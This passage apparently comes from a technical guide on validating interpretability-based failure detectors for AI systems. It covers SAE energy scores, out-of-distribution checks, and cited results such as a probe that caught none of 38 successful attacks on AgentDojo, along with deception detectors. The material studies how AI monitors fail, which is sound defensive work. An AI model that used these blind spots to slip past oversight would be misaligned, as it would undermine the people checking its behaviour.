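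The Rogan–Gladen formula does better here because recall and the false-positive rate need not change with the base rate. Applied to the signature, it gives the correct answer of 200 failures. But if failures stayed at 100 and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the formula would give about 270. Reviewers therefore have to keep reading a small random sample of conversations to find out whether failures have become more common.

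### Recognizing inputs outside the validated range

A signature should also come with a check that an input resembles those on which it was validated. The system can do part of this check without activations, by comparing the input's language, length and file type with the validation logs. For agents, Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of tool calls that used a tool seen in training, and lowered it by hiding tool names. Their combined detector lost its advantage over a simpler one when the share fell to about half, and its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% when the share reached zero.

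SAEs offer another check. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, calculate an "energy score" that is high when the SAE reconstructs an activation vector badly or when rare features are active:

E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of that data on which feature i fires. A feature that fires on half the data adds nothing to the score, while one that fires on 1% of the data and has an activation of 2 adds about 9.2.

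In a toy model trained on simple stories, putting a typo in every word increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Their method also marked successful jailbreaks as unusual.

The score measures distance from the SAE's training data, not from the validation logs. If the SAE was trained on varied text, a Korean contract may score as ordinary even if the validation logs included nothing like it. Builders could reduce this problem by recalculating s and pᵢ on the validation logs, but they would need to test whether the adjusted score works.

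These checks miss some unfamiliar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) tested a related method on image classifiers, which compares an image's SAE features with the average features of the class the classifier chose. For one classifier, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 26% of images from eight unfamiliar datasets. When a check marks a conversation as unfamiliar, the system should report the signature's result as unvalidated rather than reporting that no failure was found.

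New inputs or further training may also produce failures that a detector misses, so its measured recall can become outdated even if ordinary traffic stays the same.

### Matching the evidence to the use

Gao distinguishes three increasingly strong claims about a plain probe. The first is that the activations contain information about the target, and the second is that the probe improves on a good detector that reads only the text. The third is that the probe works as an alarm, with a threshold fixed in advance, an acceptable false-positive rate on new data and enough failures to measure recall. None of Gao's four tests supported this third claim. On AgentDojo, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual runs, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack.

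The table adapts this idea to three uses of a signature. It is a synthesis, not an established standard.

| Use | Evidence needed | The signature in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | It beats random features and works on held-out groups, and people have read the cases where it fires | Could be useful even with many false alarms |
| Ranking conversations for review | On random real logs, it finds more failures than other detectors for the same amount of reading | Finds 60 failures in 1,059 conversations, where random reading would find about one |
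| Acting automatically | The cautious limits on recall and false positives are acceptable in every important group, with range checks and regular revalidation | Would act on 999 sound replies to catch 60 failures |

A hypothesis can be useful even when the explanation behind it is wrong. The GPT-2 audit's interpretation of its strongest feature was wrong, but following it up showed that the failures were concentrated in prompts about keys.

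A recall of 60% may be good enough for ranking, because every failure found is a gain. But reviewers can't conclude from an empty queue that there were no failures, since the signature misses 40% of them.

When a system acts automatically on a detection, the acceptable error rate depends on the action. A note asking the user to check the reply against the document does little harm when it is wrong, so a precision of 38% on conversations with documents might be tolerable. Blocking the reply would require much better evidence. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers need evidence that a deception detector works before they take disruptive action on its results, such as pausing a model's deployment, especially when nothing in the model's behavior confirms the alarm.
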